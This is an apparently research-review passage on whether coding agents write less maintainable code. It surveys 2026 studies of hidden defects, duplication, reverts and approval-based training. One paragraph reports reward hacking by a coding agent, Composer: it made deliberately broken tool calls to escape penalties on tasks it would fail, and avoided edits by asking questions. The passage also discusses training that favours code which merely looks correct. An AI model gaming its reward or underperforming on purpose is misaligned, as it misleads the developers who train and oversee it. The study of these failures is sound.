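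A second experiment suggests that such cases are more common than SWE-Maintain implies. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed function bodies from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed all existing tests, then asked the same agent to resolve a real issue starting from either the rewrite or the human original. Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average loss was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does).

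Patel and colleagues then examined the issues that an agent resolved from only one of the two starting points. Standard measures of complexity and length mostly did not explain which starting point led to success. The clearest signs that agent code would cause trouble were small changes in input validation and error handling, the same kind of difference as between Outputs A and B.

The two studies therefore disagree about whether agent code that passes its tests is as good as human code, but both trace the harm mainly to wrong behaviour rather than awkward structure. Their methods could explain some of the disagreement. Patel and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, ran each task once per condition, and had as few as 16 shared tasks on one benchmark. SWE-Maintain's tasks are small (the developers' version changed a median of 17 lines), and its interval for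 the new task alone includes a loss of almost 4 points.

### What happens to code that people accept

These experiments use tests to judge changes, so they leave out the reviewer. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) examines pull requests, proposed changes that other programmers review before adding them to a project. It looks for new functions that repeat the logic of existing ones. If a programmer later fixes a bug in the original function, the copy may keep the bug.

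Researchers used a language model to turn each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, then compared every new function with the existing ones. A pull request's score was the highest similarity between one of its new functions and an existing one. Scores averaged 0.29 for agents' pull requests and 0.15 for people's. Yet reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests showed less anger and disgust than comments on people's, and more often sounded neutral or joyful.

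One would expect this if reviewers overlook duplication, but the evidence is indirect. The duplication scores come from 617 pull requests to a single project, while the comments come from a much wider set. The study did not test whether the most repetitive changes received the most positive reviews. Reviewers may simply be less inclined to get angry at a machine. Each pull request's duplication score is also the maximum over all its new functions, so a pull request that adds more functions has more chances to score highly.

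Results are more mixed in studies that follow code after it is accepted. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked the merged changes among 37,623 pull requests, opened between December 2024 and July 2025, for 90 days. Programmers later undid 11.5% of human changes, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent. The rates for the other three agents did not differ clearly from the human rate. No agent's code needed measurably more follow-up changes per line than human code.

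Kraishan concludes that the feared debt has not appeared on these measures, at least within 90 days. This is good evidence against large amounts of obviously bad code. It is much weaker evidence about hidden defects, because programmers undo a change only after noticing a problem. If an import starts dropping customer records in the autumn and nobody notices until spring, the study counts the import code as a success.

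Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for defects directly by running automatic code checkers before and after 302,579 changes that AI tools had made to 6,299 projects. They attributed 484,366 new issues to those changes, and about 9% of the changes introduced at least one. The most common type was broad exception handling, the fault in Output A, with 41,374 cases. In one case, Claude Code wrapped the loading of a data file in a handler that silently ignored every error. The project fixed it within hours.

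Of the issues the researchers could follow, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project, and the share was almost the same for issues more than nine months old. The AI tools fixed slightly more "code smells" (signs of code that is hard to maintain) than they added. But they introduced more correctness errors than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

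That contrast resembles the earlier calculation, in which training removes visible defects while hidden ones spread, but the study's two classes do not correspond to visible and hidden defects. Broad exception handling counts as a code smell, and automatic checkers found all the issues. Liu and colleagues' own inspection suggests that about one in seven reported issues was a false alarm. The study shows that swallowed errors are common in AI-written code, but it had no comparison with human changes, so it does not show that they are more common there than in human code.

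According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same Devin code can appear to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner, depending on the measure. In one project, programmers later modified 17% of the lines that agents wrote under human supervision and 93% of human lines. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%. People made almost nine in ten of the later changes to agents' code, so experiments in which only agents do the maintenance leave out the people who now do most of this work.

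*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) presents the design and hypotheses, but not yet the results, of a study of how debt builds up across releases. Three language models will solve problems that human programmers solved before 2021. The researchers will then add the estimated effect of each agent's fix to the project's real history, which assumes that the effects are independent. The estimate will therefore leave out any debt that arises when one bad fix leads an agent to write another, as in the patch library.

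AI systems may also use more tokens when they review poor code. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, had AI agents review and repair 465 agent-written pull requests. CodeHealth is a commercial score from 1 to 10 for how easy code is to maintain. Across three language models, each extra point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens. Token use differed by 22% to 35% between a typical unhealthy change and a typical healthy one. The agents worked longer on unhealthy code without writing more comments.

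The study is observational, and the association disappears after adjustment for file size, which the researchers interpret as the route by which poor code raises the cost. One of them works for CodeScene, which sells the score. The score also covers whole files, and most of a file's content usually predates the agent's change. The result therefore supports the idea that poor code has a later cost, but not that agents write poorer code than people do.

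### Which part of training is responsible

Even a clear excess of hidden defects in agents' code would not show that human raters caused it. Language models learn from existing code, in which people also catch errors and ignore them. Developers then train coding agents heavily on automated tests, and a model can learn to neglect what the tests don't check. Approval from people who judge the code at delivery is a third possible cause.

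The effects of narrow tests and human approval are especially hard to separate because both reward code that appears to work now. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a reward based on two simple tests, with no human labels, produced misleading programs. If tests are the main cause, the fourth premise could still hold, but the first, about how people weigh later problems, would explain little of the pattern. Huang and colleagues suggest that RLHF explains why repetitive code looks convincing to reviewers, but they didn't test this.

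Developers also often combine several rewards. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes the reward from running tests as low and noisy throughout training. Adding rewards for format or similarity to a reference solution gives the model more frequent feedback. But if these rewards outweigh the tests, training can favor superficial patterns without making the code more correct. The code would then look better than it is, again without a human rater being involved.

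Some companies do train on what programmers accept. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses these decisions to train Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as someone types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

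0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when p is above 25%. Suppose programmers accept a line that swallows errors 45% of the time and a more careful version 40% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.20 and 0.15, regardless of how well either version works later. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Neither figure measures how well the accepted code worked later.

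Tab only completes edits, but Cursor also uses people's reactions to train Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

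These measures capture slightly later consequences than a click on "accept" does, since programmers may reject an edit after trying it. But users typically respond within an hour of an edit, and a silent failure would score well on both measures because nobody complains about it or removes it. The company expects users to give feedback less often, and on more complete results, as tasks get longer, which would let them see more of the consequences before they respond.

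Composer also quickly found loopholes in its reward. Developers had discarded any training example in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and corrected the reward. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, which seems right for faults that users notice. The company could detect the second problem through monitoring because the agent was making visibly fewer edits.

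User approval can influence a model even when it isn't part of the training reward. GitHub trains its model for suggesting edits with an AI grader that scores whether an edit is correct and whether the displayed change is easy to read. The company then tests promising versions on users and considers how often they accept or hide suggestions when deciding which version to release. In one summer it tested nearly 30 candidates and released none. This process is like best-of-n applied to whole models, though the selection pressure is fairly weak with so few candidates.

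These accounts establish that immediate approval influences some coding products, but not how much of an agent's behaviour comes from it. According to Jackson and colleagues, simulated coding environments are still the main way to train models like Composer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits the model's performance to continued pretraining, reinforcement learning and rewards for particular behaviours, among other things. A swallowed error in the model's code could come from any of these.

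### The missing before-and-after comparison

To isolate the effect of approval, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training on human preferences. Both versions would complete the same first tasks on a set of projects. A separate agent, the same in every run, would then carry out later tasks starting from each version's code. Researchers could adapt Patel and colleagues' design, which already keeps the second agent fixed while varying who wrote the first change.

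Programmers would also need to judge the first changes at delivery, before seeing the later results. If the argument is right, they will prefer the version trained on human preferences, but its code will fail more of the hidden tests or make the later tasks harder. A third version, trained for just as long on automatic tests alone, would help identify the cause. If its failures on the hidden tests rose as much, narrow tests would be enough to explain them. If all three versions failed equally often, pretraining or a lack of skill would be a likelier explanation.

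Preference training may also change how many tasks a model can solve. A model could then make fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of them went unnoticed, so the researchers should report what share of the faulty changes passed the visible tests and won the programmers' approval.

The experiment would have to be large. SWE-Maintain has 200 later tasks, and its interval of about ±1.6 points for new tasks solved comes from pooling ten combinations of system and model. If the interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would be about ±5 points for a comparison between two versions of one model. An effect as large as the 5.6 points that Pan and colleagues found would barely exceed that margin, and the effect of a slight discount could be much smaller.
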